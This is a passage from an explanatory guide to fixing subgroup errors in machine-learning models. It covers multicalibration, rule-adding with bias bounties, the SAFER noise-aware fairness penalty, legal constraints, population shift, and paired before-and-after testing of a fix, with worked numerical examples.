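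Data used for the correction isn't available for training. On mortgage applications, the neural network had its lowest worst-group calibration error when 40% of the data went to the correction, but this lowered accuracy by about 2%. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026), the number of people needed in theory for a finite list of subgroups grows as 1/α³, where α is the permitted error, so halving α requires eight times as many people. For earlier algorithms that avoid checking every subgroup, the number required by the guarantees grew as 1/α⁷ or faster, so halving α required at least 128 times as many.

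*Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) later reported results more favourable to multicalibration. Its method, which doesn't sort predictions into bins, matched and often beat existing algorithms. Correcting the outputs generally lowered the error further, except on one dataset where the uncorrected model was already good. The two papers agree that some models need no correction but disagree about how common they are. To find out with little effort whether a model needs correction, a developer can measure subgroup calibration first, then try isotonic regression, and use multicalibration only if a gap remains and there is plenty of data.

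### Adding a rule for a failing subgroup

Globus-Harris and colleagues reduce the error rate directly. In their method, anyone who finds a subgroup g on which the model does badly submits it with a model h that does better on g. If the improvement is real, the developer adds a rule that uses h for people in g and the existing model for everyone else.

Requiring a better model excludes complaints about errors that nobody can fix, such as high error on blurred photographs. It also helps show where data is lacking, because if many people try to improve the predictions for a subgroup and all fail, the developer probably needs better data on it.

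If older women are 5% of the people and a rule lowers their error rate from 30% to 20%, the overall error rate falls by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 percentage points. The method accepts a rule only if it lowers the overall error rate by at least a set amount on held-out data, which limits the number of rules it can accept.

A rule for one group can raise the error rate of another group that overlaps with it. Suppose the developer places a second rule, for people born in East Africa, before the first. The second rule now also applies to older women born there, and the error rate for older women as a whole might rise from 20% to 24%. The developer repairs this with a third rule that uses the model from before the second rule for all older women. Such repairs can raise error rates in other groups, so the developer repeats the check after each one. For large enough groups, the procedure guarantees that no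 group with an accepted rule ends up with an error rate much higher than its lowest earlier one.

By the paper's formula, the guarantee requires a held-out test set of about 690 million people to check 1,000 submissions with 95% confidence and a tolerance of 1 percentage point of overall error. The paper mentions refinements that would reduce this number about tenfold. In practice, the method uses far fewer people, so the formal guarantee no longer holds.

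Globus-Harris and colleagues tested it on American census data with 11 groups defined by race, sex or age, starting from a deliberately crude model. Error fell in every group that received rules. The overall error rate differed by 0.04 points between two orders of the groups, but the rate for Black people differed by 6.5 points, although they describe the final results as similar whatever the order.

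They also ran a small "bias bounty", in which 83 students in 36 teams competed to find such subgroups. One successful team cut the overall error rate from 28.0% to 16.7% in 15 steps. The first two steps, separate models for men and for women, brought it to 17.0%. The other 13 helped small groups. For example, the error rate for people over 30 who worked unpaid in a family business fell from 22.6% to 14.5%, which fits a drop from 14 errors to 9 among 62 people. The students could see held-out results after every attempt, so some of the later gains may be due to chance. Teams that combined their own judgement with automated searches did better than teams that relied on automation.

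*The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) reports a concern that companies running their own bounties have a conflict of interest and little incentive to act on what people find.

### Penalising only gaps that chance can't explain

Most training methods treat every observed gap as real. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes SAFER, a training penalty that gives little weight to gaps within the range of sampling noise. The penalty relies on significant excess, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of a gap's confidence interval, or zero if the interval contains zero.

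| Observed gap | 95% interval | Significant excess |
|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 3 to 21 | 3 points |
| −12 points | −21 to −3 | 3 points |
| 20 points | −5 to 45 | 0 |

The audit averages this over all subgroups. Training can't use the measure directly, because a yes-or-no decision doesn't change smoothly as the model changes. SAFER replaces each decision with a steep curve around the threshold. It applies most of its penalty to the part of a gap above a noise limit, and a small extra penalty to every gap. It recalculates the limit during training but holds it fixed within each step, so the model can't reduce the penalty simply by making its estimates noisier.

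The tests covered gaps in true positive rates on five tabular datasets. They compared methods using the version of each with the lowest log loss, and so the best predictions, among those that at least halved the average significant excess. Predicting 50% for everyone gives a log loss of 0.69. On the Adult income data, with 228 subgroups averaging 20 training examples, SAFER scored 0.383 and a penalty on every observed gap scored 0.411. SAFER also did best on the other four datasets, though on German Credit the scores were nearly equal, at 0.535 and 0.536.

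A separate test on German Credit gives the strongest evidence for ignoring gaps that could be noise. The training set had only 500 people across 32 subgroups, so almost no gap was statistically clear. SAFER kept its log loss near 0.53 even with a high penalty. Without the noise limit, log loss rose to 0.69, so the model had lost nearly all its predictive value to fix gaps that might not exist.

The comparison somewhat favours SAFER because the paper scores all methods by the quantity that SAFER's penalty imitates. The measure also scores a real gap in a small subgroup as zero until there is enough data to establish it, much like the "optimist" test, which starts from the assumption that a model is fair. Developers who use SAFER should therefore list the subgroups that are too small to judge and collect more data on them. So far the evidence covers only tabular data with at most a few hundred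 subgroups, not images or text.

### Attribute labels, the law and changing populations

Group DRO needs everyone's group during training but not when the model is in use. Multicalibration and added rules need it for every new case, because the group determines which correction applies. A bank that doesn't record region of birth can't use a rule for women born in East Africa. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* includes a version for this situation that predicts the group and the outcome together, so its corrections depend on how accurate those predictions are.

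The law may forbid a correction even if it reduces error. Since 1991, US employment law has banned adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A hiring tool that used a separate threshold for Black women would very probably break that rule. Developers of medical software have more freedom, since doctors already use different normal ranges for men and women. The European Union's AI Act requires "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate possible biases" in data, but Němeček and colleagues note that it leaves developers to choose a definition of fairness. More data, better photographs and corrected labels carry the least legal risk because they don't treat anyone differently when the model is in use.

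A correction can also go out of date. Suppose a new treatment cuts the share of those older women who return to hospital from 40% to 25%. The original predictions would now be right, and the 15-point shift would make them wrong. Multicalibration offers some protection if only the mix of people changes, such as when more patients are older women, because each subgroup's predictions are still accurate, but it doesn't help if the relation between the records and the outcome changes. The guarantees of Globus-Harris and colleagues likewise hold only for the population that supplied the data.

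### Verifying a fix

A fix needs testing on a fresh sample, just as a subgroup found by searching does. Running the old and new models on the same new people makes the comparison much more sensitive, because the auditor can count the people whose results changed. Here is an invented example.

| | People | Errors, old model | Errors, new model | Fixed | Newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger women | 1,000 | 80 | 82 | 20 | 22 |
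| Younger men | 1,000 | 70 | 71 | 18 | 19 |
| Older women | 400 | 80 | 60 | 35 | 15 |
| Older men | 400 | 40 | 58 | 8 | 26 |

For older women, the new model fixed 35 errors and made 15 new ones, a net gain of 20. The standard error of that gain is roughly √(35 + 15), or 7.1, so the gain is 2.8 standard errors from zero. Treating the two models' results as if they came from different people would give only 1.9.

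The worst-case error has fallen from 20% to 15% and the overall error rate has barely moved, but the error rate for older men has risen from 10% to 14.5%. Their net loss of 18 is 3.1 standard errors from zero. Reporting only the worst-case and overall error rates would hide this increase and make the fix look like a success.

The auditor should therefore publish every cell's results before and after the fix, including those the fix did not target, and decide in advance how much worse any cell may get. If the limit were 2 percentage points, this fix would fail, and the developer would have to find out why the new model does worse on older men before releasing it.
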